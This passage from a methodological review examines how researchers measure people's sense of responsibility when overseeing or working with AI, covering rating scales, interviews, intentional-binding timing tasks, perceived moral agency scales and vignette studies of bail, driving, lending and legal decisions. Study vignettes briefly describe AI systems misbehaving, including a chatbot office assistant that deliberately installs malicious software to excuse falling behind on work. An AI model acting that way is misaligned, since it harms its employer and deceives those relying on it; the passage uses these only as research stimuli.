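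Even items that seem to belong together can get different answers. Faas and colleagues put "I caused the drone to crash" under the same heading as a statement that the participant could have prevented the crash. On the last flight, an overseer might reasonably agree that her choice caused the crash and still suspect, correctly, that no choice would have prevented it. They also put "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone" and "I understand why the drone crashed" together under the heading of knowledge. Someone who works out the reason afterwards can agree with the second statement, but learning it too late doesn't make her any more blameworthy.

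For most studies of oversight, the best choice is probably four items, reported separately: duty, having contributed, blame, and whether the person could have prevented the outcome. A researcher who wants a reliable score for one of these can write two or three versions of that item.

### A rating or an open account

Ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare, but they don't include people's reasons. Faas and colleagues therefore also asked participants, after every decision, which information they had used and why they had passed over the other options. One person wrote that the camera had broken and the drone could not continue its route. Such answers helped show that participants were paying attention and had reasons for their decisions, but they didn't show how responsible anyone felt, since none of the open questions was about responsibility.

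Devitt (2022) proposes asking military operators who choose targets with the help of AI open questions about responsibility. She wants to add these questions, called Decision Responsibility Probes, to an established interview technique, the critical decision method. In this method, an interviewer takes an experienced person back through a real and difficult decision, step by step, and asks what they noticed, expected and considered at each point. With the probes, the interviewer can also ask when the operator stopped feeling responsible, and what had just happened.

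A rating scale would miss when a person's sense of responsibility changed. Suppose two operators both rate their responsibility for a strike at 3 out of 7. The first felt mildly responsible throughout, while the second felt fully responsible until the system ranked the targets for her, and hardly at all after that. Only the second operator's account gives the system's designers a specific screen to reconsider, the one that ranks the targets.

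Devitt worries about people who feel too much responsibility as well as those who feel too little. She argues that militaries can put conscientious people in situations where layers of AI steer them toward compliance, so they can hardly act on their own judgment. Some may then become detached from their work. Others may feel overly responsible for one part of a large system, or suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress about having taken part in something they believe was wrong. An interviewer who treated every high level of felt responsibility as a good sign would overlook the people who feel too much.

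Open accounts also have serious weaknesses. The operator knows how the strike ended and may change her memory to fit the outcome. If she could face an inquiry, she has reasons to be careful about saying when she stopped feeling responsible. Interviews take time, and researchers need agreed rules for classifying the answers, so samples are usually small. It makes sense to interview a few people first to find out which moments and meanings matter to them, and then write rating items for a larger group.

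### Judging time instead of responsibility

All of these methods depend on what people are able and willing to say. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* describes another difficulty in measuring the sense of agency, the experience of bringing about an action and its effects. The obvious question to ask is "Did you do that?", but this seems bizarre when nobody else could have done it. Psychologists have therefore looked for indirect measures that do not require people to judge their own agency.

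The best-known indirect measure of the sense of agency is intentional binding, also called temporal binding. In a typical experiment, a person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the length of the gap. When people act voluntarily and their action causes the effect, the action seems to happen slightly later and the effect slightly earlier, so the gap seems shorter. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

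Researchers score the estimates in different ways. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, had people hold down a key for as long as they thought the gap had lasted, then divided the judged time by the actual time. Someone who holds the key for 720 milliseconds after a gap of 800 scores 0.9. Caspar and colleagues had people pick a number of milliseconds on a scale. They then subtracted each person's average from each of that person's estimates and divided by the standard deviation of those estimates, which corrects for some people tending to give higher numbers than others. In both cases a lower score counts as more agency, and only differences between conditions are informative.

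These judgments can be crude. In the first experiment by Le and colleagues, the average estimates were 740, 770 and 820 milliseconds for actual gaps of 600, 800 and 1,000 milliseconds. An extra 400 milliseconds added only 80 to the average estimate.

### Three experiments with ratings and judged time

In their first experiment, Le and colleagues asked 123 people online to stop a growing circle by pressing a key. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the most. In some rounds they worked alone. In others, a virtual partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling face, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a program set to step in on 30% of rounds. A second experiment, with 102 people, added rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act. The table gives the average ratings and time judgments for rounds in which the participants stopped the circle.

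| Condition | Control rating (1–100), exp. 1 | Control rating, exp. 2 | Judged ÷ actual time, exp. 1 | Judged ÷ actual time, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby only watching | – | 69.7 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people reported less control, but their judged intervals were shorter, which would normally indicate more agency. These results don't show that people who work with a machine deny a responsibility they still feel, because nobody in these experiments rated responsibility. Participants rated their control on a slider from "No Control" to "Full Control". Le and colleagues suggest that these ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, and a news article, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026), reported that participants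 "consciously felt less responsible". But a person can have little control over an outcome and still feel responsible for it, as a parent may for a child's accident.

The control ratings are also hard to take literally. In another condition of the first experiment, people watched the circle stop by itself and could not affect it, yet they rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average. A drop in reported control is also not specific to artificial partners. In three earlier experiments, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* found that people reported less control with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

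The evidence that judged time moved in the opposite direction is weaker. The difference between working alone and working with Bobby was statistically significant in both experiments, but Le and colleagues describe the support from the first as anecdotal under a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. In the second experiment, the average when Bobby only watched fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so it is not clear that the effect depends on Bobby being able to act. If the effect is real, Le and colleagues have an explanation that does not involve responsibility. People working with Bobby could also wait and let him stop the circle, and earlier studies had found more binding when people had more actions to choose from.

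Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) came closer to real oversight in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to bystanders. They decided without AI support, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets reported less responsibility with either AI than without one, while the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials.

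Although these results sound like those of the experiment with Bobby, they don't show that AI advice lowered the responsibility cadets reported while raising the agency they implicitly felt. The two findings come from different comparisons. Cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI than when they worked without one, while their implicit agency was higher in moral trials than in non-moral ones. A cadet facing a hard choice may bind her action more closely to its effect whether or not an AI advises her.

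In the electric shock experiments by Caspar and colleagues, participants gave orders or passed them on. As commanders, participants decided freely whether to order each shock, and either a human or a robot carried out the order. As intermediaries, they relayed the experimenter's orders to a human. In the first study, with 38 people, felt responsibility averaged 82% for commanders of the robot, 81% for commanders of a human, and 56% for intermediaries. Since commanders' ratings were almost the same whether a robot or a human carried out the order, the freedom to decide seems to explain most of the gap between commanders and intermediaries.

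The first study did not measure binding because the shock came 2.5 to 6 seconds after the key press, too long a delay for the method. A second study, with 48 people, used shorter delays. This time commanders did feel more responsible when a robot carried out their orders (86% on average) than when a human did (76%), perhaps because they could share responsibility with a human. Intermediaries averaged 56%. The judged intervals, usable for 28 participants, did not differ between the three conditions, and a Bayesian analysis favored the hypothesis of no difference. Because participants never delivered the shock themselves, Caspar and colleagues could not say whether the sense of agency was equally strong or equally weak in all three roles.

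### Hidden responsibility or something else

If binding revealed responsibility that people feel but do not report, it should at least rise and fall with their ratings when they have no obvious reason to misreport. Sometimes it does. In *Only giving orders* (2018), people rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely which key to press and at 41% when they followed orders, and they also judged intervals to be longer under orders, which indicates weaker binding. But among the intermediaries who passed on orders, only the ratings fell. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in an older experiment, in which pairs of people took turns moving a finger to produce tones. Followers reported less responsibility for the tones than leaders did, but both showed about the same amount of binding.

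None of these experiments contains independent evidence that the people whose ratings fell were hiding how responsible they felt. Someone who believes they were could still explain each result, perhaps by saying that people under orders really do feel less responsible while intermediaries and followers only say they do, but the explanation would change with every result.

A simpler explanation is that the measures are about different things. A responsibility rating is a judgment about an outcome and who decided what, while a time estimate concerns the link between a movement and what follows it within a second or so. The estimate may not even be specific to intentional action. Le and colleagues cite studies that found binding when one event caused another without anyone intending it, and they use the measure provided the experimenter controls for causation. *The sense of agency in near and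 far space* (2026) reports preliminary signs that the distance of an effect changes how long the interval seems, apparently for reasons unrelated to agency. It recommends more natural tasks, such as steering or handling objects, instead of a single button press.

One result does link binding to moral conduct. In the second shock study, commanders with shorter judged intervals ordered fewer shocks. The correlation was .44, but the group was small and excluded people who had ordered almost no shocks or almost only shocks, and the result was inconclusive for orders to a human. If it holds up, it would show that people who experience their actions and the effects as more closely linked are less willing to cause harm, though they could still differ in how much blame they think they deserve.

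Binding also has limits that matter for oversight. Caspar and colleagues note that when an effect comes more than about four seconds after the action, people's time judgments no longer reflect changes in their sense of agency. In the loan case, the baker loses his contract weeks after the officer clicks, well past that limit. The method also needs an action to time, so Le and colleagues had to drop every round in which the participant did nothing. Overseers often fail by omission, such as by not opening a credit file, and an omission has no key press from which to measure an interval.

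## Asking how responsible the machine is

The loan officer can answer questions about the matching system as well as about herself. A researcher might ask her whether the system can tell a fair refusal from an unfair one, whether it ought to treat applicants fairly, or whether it is responsible for what happened to the baker. She could answer no, yes and yes without contradicting herself. Researchers have instruments for each question, but their names make it easy to choose the wrong one.

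### Whether the machine seems able to act morally

J. Banks published the Perceived Moral Agency scale in 2019 to measure how far people see a machine as a moral agent. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots, lists it as the *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* and describes ten items in two groups. The morality items cover moral reasoning and moral intuition. The dependency items cover reliance on programming or other human control, so people who agree with them see less agency in the machine. The catalogue doesn't have permission to print the items, but an invented example of a dependency item is "The system can only do what its programmers built it to do."

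The loan officer might agree with that statement, reject every morality item, and so give the matching system a very low score. She could still call the system responsible for the refusal, because neither group of items is about responsibility for an outcome.

Researchers sometimes reword the scale. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all aged 18 to 23, to imagine consulting a chatbot about a moral dilemma. They turned the dependency items into positive statements about autonomous reasoning and decision-making. The two versions are not equivalent, because a person can deny that a chatbot does only what its programmers intended, since it often surprises them, and also deny that it decides anything for itself.

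Liew and colleagues sensibly analyzed the two groups of items separately. People who found the chatbot more autonomous tended to find it more moral, though the association was weak. People who found it likeable or intelligent gave it higher morality ratings, but not higher agency ratings. A friendly manner isn't evidence that a chatbot can tell right from wrong, so the morality score may partly reflect how much people approve of it.

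*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) offers a similar hint. In its first experiment, 727 people in the United States read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. The assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse to fall behind with its work. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to do various good and bad things, such as saving someone in danger at its own risk. Manoli and colleagues call these ratings positive and negative moral agency. For the human assistant, the ratings for good conduct correlated with Banks's scale at .64 and the ratings for bad conduct at −.58. If Banks's scale measured only the ability to make moral choices, the negative correlation would be strange, because deliberate wrongdoing requires that ability as much as good conduct does.

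*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) includes responsibility in its measure of "moral agency". Participants rated from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be for a machine to harm a person, and how far the machine would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The paper averages the two ratings. They were closely related, with an internal consistency of .82, but one person can still rate them very differently. Someone who thinks that a self-driving car must never hit a pedestrian, but that its manufacturer deserves all the blame if it does, might answer 100 and 0, and the average would hide the difference.

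### Whether it seems to have purposes

People who credit a machine with moral choices presumably see it as making choices. The Perceived Agency scale, which J.G. Trafton and colleagues published in 2024, measures this precondition. They define perceived agency as the impression that something acts mainly from its own thoughts and feelings rather than in response to its surroundings.

The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* lists 13 scored items and an attention check, "has a face". Some items are about purposes, such as "has goals" and "wanted to perform these actions". Others are about versatility, such as how well the machine would act in a local theater production or host a dinner party for the respondent's friends.

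The bank's matching system would get a low score because it only compares names. A general-purpose chatbot would probably score much higher because it can communicate with people and perform many types of tasks. But if the chatbot made the same false match, its ability to do other tasks would be no reason to blame it more. Similarly, a cat has goals, but few people hold it morally responsible for killing a bird. The scale is therefore better suited to checking whether people saw two machines differently, or to explaining why they blamed one of them more, than to measuring blame.

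### Whether it should have duties

Only five of the 30 items in the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale, which K.K. Mays and colleagues published in 2024, are about responsibilities. Nineteen are about rights, such as voting, owning copyrights and forming trade unions. Six are about capabilities, including "It is OK to create robots that can jump higher than any person can." The HRI Scale Database's *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* lists all the items, which respondents rate on a seven-point scale.

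These five statements are about duties. One is "Robots have a responsibility to behave with integrity, honesty, and fairness", and another is that robots have a responsibility to respect human life. None describes a failure or mentions blame. They are also about robots in general, so two respondents may give different answers only because one is thinking of a household robot and the other of a weapon.

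People can also agree with these statements without assigning any duty to a robot. "Robots have a responsibility to respect human life" could mean that a robot owes something to the people around it, or it could be shorthand for saying that engineers should build robots that do not kill anyone. To find out which a respondent means, a researcher could add a matching statement about the engineers and ask which of the two is closer to the respondent's view.

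### Whether it is responsible for a particular harm

A question about responsibility for a specific act, such as the baker's refusal, has to mention that act. *Ethics 4.0*, a study of reactions to a nurse called Lena who was either a human or a robot, measured moral responsibility with three items about the case participants had read. One was "Lena is responsible for the decision it/she made". Participants rated each item from 1 to 7, and the paper averages the three ratings.

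The item has the right target and event, but "responsible" is at least as ambiguous here as in the statement about the drone crash. People say that a faulty wire was responsible for a fire without blaming the wire. When they say that a robot was responsible, they may be blaming it or only naming it as the cause. Experiments that vary the question or the machine give some idea of how people use the word.

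### Bail decisions and eight kinds of responsibility

In the bail surveys by Lima and colleagues, respondents judged humans and machines using the same statements. The cases came from the records of 100 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each respondent read eight cases. A human advised on or made the bail decision in four of them, and an AI program did so in the other four. When the human or program only gave advice, a human judge always followed it.

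| Kind of responsibility | Claim about the human or program | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Should ensure that the defendant's rights are protected | Higher for humans | Higher for humans |
| Task | Has the task of protecting those rights | Higher for humans | Higher for humans |
| Authority | Has the authority to prevent further offenses | Higher for humans | Higher for humans |
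| Skill | Has the skills needed to protect those rights | Higher for humans | Higher for humans |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | Slightly higher for humans | No significant difference |
| Cause | Gave advice or made a decision that led to the outcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Blame | Should be blamed for the bad outcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
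| Praise | Should be praised for the good outcome | No significant difference | Higher for humans |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Whether people hold machines as responsible as humans depends on the statement used to measure responsibility. Asking only about tasks would have shown that people hold machines less responsible, while asking only about blame, which Lima and colleagues count as the same kind of responsibility as praise, would have shown no difference.

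The purpose mentioned in the statements also made a small difference. Half of the respondents rated statements about protecting the defendant's rights, and the other half rated statements about preventing new offenses. Ratings were slightly higher for the statements about rights for every kind of responsibility except answerability. Lima and colleagues suggest that a judge has more control over a defendant's rights than over whether the defendant commits another crime.

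Respondents gave humans and machines similar blame ratings, but they were reluctant to blame either. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all for both, so the similarity doesn't mean that people blamed the program as they would blame a guilty judge. Lima and colleagues suggest that liability ratings were low because people may expect the court or the government to pay, or may think that no compensation is due. Many American states pay nothing to people they have wrongly imprisoned. Since each respondent judged both humans and machines, some may also have given similar answers to be consistent.

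### A warning system with and without AI

Bail programs give advice about people, so respondents may have thought of them as something like junior judges. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) uses a simpler machine, an AI assistant in a car that can warn the driver by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. The driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. Depending on the version of the story, the assistant is on or off, and the cars either crash or do not.

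In the main study, 746 participants each read one version. They rated statements such as "The sensory AI-assistant deserves blame for the accident" on a slider from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). A control study with 194 people reused the crash story with a warning device that had no AI. The table shows how much average responsibility ratings changed when the system was on instead of off.

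| Version | Driver | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 (not significant) | −14 (not significant) |

Participants held the driver less responsible and the AI assistant more responsible when the assistant was switched on. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. After a crash, they still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points on average. When there was no crash, they gave the two about equal responsibility for avoiding one.

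Participants did not rate the device without AI as more responsible when it was switched on. The evidence that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. The driver's rating fell by 17 points with the plain device, which is not so far from the 28-point drop with the AI assistant. The smaller drop was not significant in the main statistical model, but Longin and colleagues also give a range of plausible values for it, from about 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. Onlookers may hold a driver somewhat less responsible when she has any working warning system, perhaps because they feel that she did her best with the equipment she had.

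Participants also described the AI assistant as a tool rather than an agent, regardless of how it behaved or what happened. Longin and colleagues see a conflict between this belief and the responsibility ratings, since people do not usually hold tools responsible. The two would conflict if "responsible" meant morally responsible. But if some participants meant only that the assistant caused the outcome, as a faulty wire can be responsible for a fire, they could consistently call it both responsible and a tool.

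### Giving the machine a mind

A researcher can also keep the machine's actions the same and change how human it seems. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) did this in two experiments, after a correlational study. All three studies used stories in which an AI system does something offensive or unfair. In one story, based on a real incident, a photo program labels a man's African American friends as gorillas.

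In the first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they gave the AI 8%, the programmer 40% and the company 35%. They also rated whether the AI was aware of its surroundings, could plan and make intentional decisions, could feel emotions and had a personality. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share.

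The second study had 163 participants. One story was about a program that decides which hospital staff get vaccinated first. Some participants also read that the program was called Tay, a tall man of 30 who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. This time participants rated separately how much each party was "at fault", from 1 to 7. The average for the AI was 3.0 with the invented personality and 2.4 without it.

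In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They divided 100% among five parties. When the story presented the AI as Tony, a fun-loving guitar player who is aware of situations and makes intentional decisions, the AI's share was 10% rather than 6%, and the company's was 23% rather than 29%. Joo takes this as a first sign that companies could use a humanlike AI as a scapegoat.

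The evidence for scapegoating is thin. When the shares have to add up to 100%, participants who give the AI more must give somebody else less, even if they think no better of the company than before. In the second study, where the ratings were separate, the company's average was slightly but not significantly higher with the humanlike AI. Joo acknowledges that the result depends on how participants gave their answers and advises caution. The third study also tested only for differences in the predicted direction, and neither result would have been significant in a two-sided test.

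Joo's personalities were rather extravagant, but a few verbs in an ordinary story can suggest a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on "mentalistic" descriptions, which explain an action by what the agent thinks or wants. In an invented example, the mentalistic version is "The robot wanted to finish quickly and did not care about the visitors", and the plainer version is "The robot finished quickly, and a visitor was hurt."

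When the stories described mental states, participants held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, although they did not see the bad ones as more intentional. They rated both responsibility and intention higher for a human when the consequences were bad. After the researchers removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about moral responsibility, people saw more intention in good consequences than in bad ones and gave more praise for the good than blame for the bad, for both robots and humans. The paper suggests that people choose charitable explanations when a story does not mention a guilty state of mind.

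The reversal appeared after both the story and the question changed, so it is hard to attribute it to either change alone. It is still a reason for caution when comparing studies. Kneer and Christen's robot pilot might have received a different rating in a plainer story, or for a successful mission.

### Whether people mean only cause or malfunction

All these results are open to the same objection as Kneer and Christen's results. People who call a machine responsible may mean only that it caused the harm or did not work properly. If so, the ratings would be consistent with some philosophers' view that machines cannot be fitting targets of blame.

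One reply is that people's answers change with the wording. In the bail surveys, respondents agreed more that a decision had led to the outcome than that the human or program should be blamed for it, so they did not treat "blame" as another word for "cause". But the ratings for cause and blame tended to rise and fall together, and the comparison between humans and machines came out the same for both. Longin and colleagues also found the same pattern across their ratings of responsibility, blame, praise and cause. Varying the wording therefore does least to answer the objection for machines, where it matters most, because people may blame a machine simply for its causal role.

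Lima and colleagues explain their results with a theory that makes this worry more serious. According to the path model of blame, people first ask whether someone caused a bad event and then whether they did so intentionally. If not, people ask whether the person should have prevented it and could have done so. Respondents thought that the AI program had less of a duty than a human and fewer of the necessary skills, so if they had followed the whole model, they should have blamed the program less, unless they thought it had acted intentionally. Perhaps they stopped at the question of cause when they judged the machine, or perhaps they blamed everyone so little that no difference could show.

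The control study with the plain warning device counts against the simplest version of the objection. If people assigned some responsibility to any device that played a part in an accident, the device without AI should have received some when it was on. Credit for avoiding a crash is also hard to explain as a report of malfunction, because nothing had gone wrong. But people may believe that an AI system influences a driver more than a plain warning device does, in which case the difference in responsibility would still reflect beliefs about cause.

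Joo's second study is harder to reconcile with the causal reading. Tay's hiking and coffee had no bearing on how the program ranked hospital staff, yet people who knew about these details found the program more at fault. People reporting only what the program had done should have given the same answer either way. Even so, the program's average rating was 3.0, below the midpoint of the scale, while the programmers and the company averaged about 6. At most, the result suggests that a humanlike description adds a little blame of a more personal kind.

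People also blame machines for doing nothing. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three studies of moral dilemmas that support their earlier finding that people blame robots more for inaction. A robot that stands by while people die has not caused their deaths the way a falling rock would. Those who blame it seem to think it should have acted, which is closer to a judgment about duty than about cause. They might still mean that a properly designed robot would have stepped in, which would be a complaint about its makers.

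People's own explanations of their answers would be the most direct evidence, but there are few of them. Joo recommends that future studies analyze people's reasons for assigning blame. Lima et al. interviewed six people to check how they understood the statements, but three were colleagues experienced in designing such studies, who were probably less likely than an ordinary respondent to read "should be blamed" loosely.

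The objection doesn't fully explain people's answers, since they change with details that don't alter what the machine does. It may well be right about many individual answers, but none of these studies can show how many.

### Questions that separate the readings

As with questions about oneself, a separate item for each possible meaning helps to show what people have in mind. These invented items are about the baker's refusal:

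| Reading | Item |
|---|---|
| Cause | "The system's mistake led to the refusal." |
| Malfunction | "The system did not work as its makers intended." |
| Duty | "It was the system's task to make sure the debt was really the baker's." |
| Moral ability | "The system was able to understand that the refusal was unfair." |
| Blame | "The system itself deserves blame, apart from the people who built it or used it." |

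Someone who agrees with the first two items and rejects the others is describing the system as a faulty object. Agreement with the blame item is more convincing if the person also agrees with the item about moral ability. A person who blames the system but denies that it could understand anything may be expressing annoyance, or may not accept that blame requires understanding, and the researcher should ask before deciding which. Each item should have a "this question makes no sense" option, so that people who find it absurd to blame software are not counted with those who find it slightly blameworthy.

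Changing the story can better distinguish people who are reporting a malfunction from people who are assigning blame. In one version, the system makes the false match because a memory chip has failed. In the other, every part works, but the system gives too much weight to names. People who use "responsible" to report a malfunction should give a higher rating when the chip has failed, while people who judge the system as they would a human should give a lower one, because a broken part excuses the system much as a sudden illness would excuse the loan officer.

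Two more versions of the story would help researchers interpret the size of the ratings. In one, a human assistant confuses the two men, and in the other, the bank uses a printed list of debtors. If people hold the system about as responsible as the list, they probably mean that the system contained or produced wrong information. The wording should be the same in every version, and the story should leave out verbs such as "wanted" and "decided" unless the researcher is studying their effect.

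After participants rate blame, the researcher can ask, "Why did you choose that answer?" Two people may both choose 5 out of 7 for different reasons. One may write that a bug made the system mix up two customers, and the other that the system couldn't be bothered to check.

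## Rating oneself and the machine together

A researcher can have the loan officer rate both herself and the matching system in two main ways. One is a single slider with "me" at one end and "the system" at the other, on which the officer marks how the responsibility divides between them. The other is a separate scale for each, for instance from 0 to 100. Joo's method of having people divide 100% among several parties works like the slider.

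### What a slider can miss

Suppose the officer uses separate scales twice, before and after the bank installs a more capable system.

| Time | Herself | The system | Total | Her share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 60 | 140 | 57% |
| After | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% |

Her felt responsibility has halved, but her share has risen from 57% to 67%. If she had marked her share on a slider, it would have moved ten points toward her, and the researcher might have concluded that she felt more responsible than before.

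The gap argument predicts a fall in the total responsibility that overseers assign, which would happen if they held themselves less responsible without holding the machine more responsible. A slider cannot show this fall because it always divides the same 100 points. A mark in the exact middle is also ambiguous, since it could come from someone who thinks both parties are fully responsible or from someone who thinks neither is.

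People may use a slider to show something other than shares of responsibility. The officer might set it by the difference between the two parties, which is 20 points both times, and so leave it where it was. If the question asks which party is more responsible, she might use the distance from the middle to show how sure she is.

On separate scales, some people give everybody high ratings, which is less of a problem on a slider. People who rate two parties on the same page also compare them, so the officer may give herself a lower rating if she has just given the system a high one. Researchers can ask about the parties in random order and check whether the order changes the ratings.

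### Four lending experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four experiments that used sliders, with 1,801 people in total. In each story, an audit held an employee and a partner, either an AI system or a human colleague, jointly responsible for an error. Nothing showed which of them had made it. Some participants imagined being on the team themselves, and others read about an employee.

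In the table, a higher number means more responsibility for oneself or for the employee, and 50 means an equal split.

| Experiment and error | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination | One's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2. Falsified information | An employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
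| 3. Loans too large to repay | One's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4. Discrimination | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4. Discrimination | One's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(The paper gives the AI average for falsified information as both 64.59 and 65.59. The lower figure fits the overall effect it reports for that experiment.)

The human's share of responsibility was about 10 points larger with an AI partner than with a human one in every comparison. The paper concludes that people working with AI take more responsibility on themselves, even when they could easily blame the machine. But a person's share can grow without her feeling more responsible. A participant might rate herself at 60 with either partner, but rate a human colleague at 60 and an AI system at 40. Her share would be 50% with the colleague and 60% with the AI, about the same difference as in the experiments, although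 she felt equally responsible in both cases. If she rated herself at 45 and the AI at 30, her share would still be 60%, but she would feel less responsible than she did with the colleague.

The paper's own explanation fits both of these possibilities. In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to show which team member had more freedom to plan the work and make decisions. They gave the employee more of this freedom when the partner was an AI system, and the difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI partner raised the employee's share of responsibility. Perhaps participants thought the AI was too constrained to be responsible for much and assigned the rest to the human. But the freedom sliders have the same weakness as the responsibility sliders, because they can't show whether the employee seemed freer or the AI less free. The later experiments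 tested two other explanations, that AI threatens people's sense of worth and that it seems to lack a mind, and neither accounted for the effect.

Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, people with an AI partner averaged 47.8, slightly on the AI's side of the middle. Their answers had a standard deviation of 33, more than the 29 that answers spread evenly over the whole slider would give. Many participants must have put most of the responsibility on themselves, and many others on the AI. With a human partner, the standard deviation was only 24.

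### A legal decision with separate ratings

A study that had people rate the human and the AI separately seems to contradict the lending experiments. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults each read one of three versions of a legal decision that had turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants then rated a fictional human reviewer and an AI system from 1 to 7 on five statements each.

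| What the AI did | Human reviewer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Found and organized documents, while the reviewer assessed the evidence | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision that the reviewer could inspect, change or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The average ratings for the reviewer and the AI added up to 7.55 in the first version, 7.66 in the second and 8.63 in the third, so the total did not fall as responsibility moved from the reviewer to the AI. A slider would have shown that shift, but only separate ratings show the total. Even when the AI did most of the work, these onlookers did not think responsibility had largely disappeared.

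Researchers who calculate shares from such ratings should first subtract 1 from each, because the scale starts at 1. The reviewer's share in the first version is then 82%, compared with 74% from the raw ratings.

The reviewer in the third version had less authority as well as a more capable system, as if the bank had improved the loan officer's software and also stopped her from questioning its reasoning. Someone with so little control has a good excuse whether she is checking the work of an AI or of a senior colleague. Liu and Li acknowledge that their study cannot separate the two changes, so it is too early to conclude that people excuse a human because an AI was involved. Their five statements also mix legal responsibility, accountability, blame and the duty to prevent errors, so the averages don't show which of these fell most.

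### What each study compared AI with

Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, asked 138 people about work they had just done, whereas participants in the legal study judged somebody else's work. People completed a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant, and those who used the assistant felt less responsible.

Rose and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. People who used the assistant felt that they had less control over the text, had put less of themselves into it, knew it less well and saw less of themselves in it. All four feelings were associated with weaker ownership, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in responsibility. But the experiment randomly assigned use of the assistant, not feelings of ownership, so some people may have disowned the text because they did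 not feel responsible for it. With 138 people, the study could also have missed a small effect of the assistant on responsibility that did not depend on ownership.

The three results conflict much less once the comparisons are clear:

| Study | Whose responsibility | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Lending experiments | One's own or an employee's, in an imagined case | An AI partner and a human partner with the same task |
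| Liu and Li | A fictional reviewer's | A large role for AI and a small one, with the reviewer's authority changing too |
| Rose and colleagues | One's own, after doing the task | Writing with an AI assistant and writing by hand |

All three could be right. Suppose the loan officer would rate her responsibility at 80 if she worked alone, 60 with an AI system and 50 with a colleague. Replacing the colleague with the system would raise her rating by 10 points, while giving her the system when she had been working alone would lower it by 20. A study of whether AI makes people feel less responsible needs to specify what the AI replaces.

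The difference between judging oneself and judging others probably explains less. In the fourth lending experiment, people gave themselves a share of the responsibility 8 to 10 points smaller than they gave an employee in the same position, but having an AI partner raised both shares by similar amounts. These participants only imagined working at a bank, though, and someone who has actually signed forty refusals might answer differently.

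How people use AI also matters. In *Between the Spark and the System*, 400 people did a creative task with an AI system that either supported their work or automated it, and those who received support felt more ownership of the result. The experiment measured ownership, not responsibility, but it gives reason to expect that writers who ask a chatbot for suggestions will rate their responsibility differently from those who ask for a finished text.

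### Drivers who could not take over in time

In the legal study, the reviewer's rating fell as her control did, but a study of automated driving found no such relationship. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 people and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Participants read about a car that had been driving itself successfully for a long time. It then encountered a situation it could not handle and prompted the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed.

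In one of the five versions, the driver was paying full attention. In the other four, the driver was distracted for a short or a longer time, either deliberately (looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen) or unintentionally (daydreaming). Participants rated how aware the driver was and whether the driver could take over successfully. They then separately rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident, from 0 to 100.

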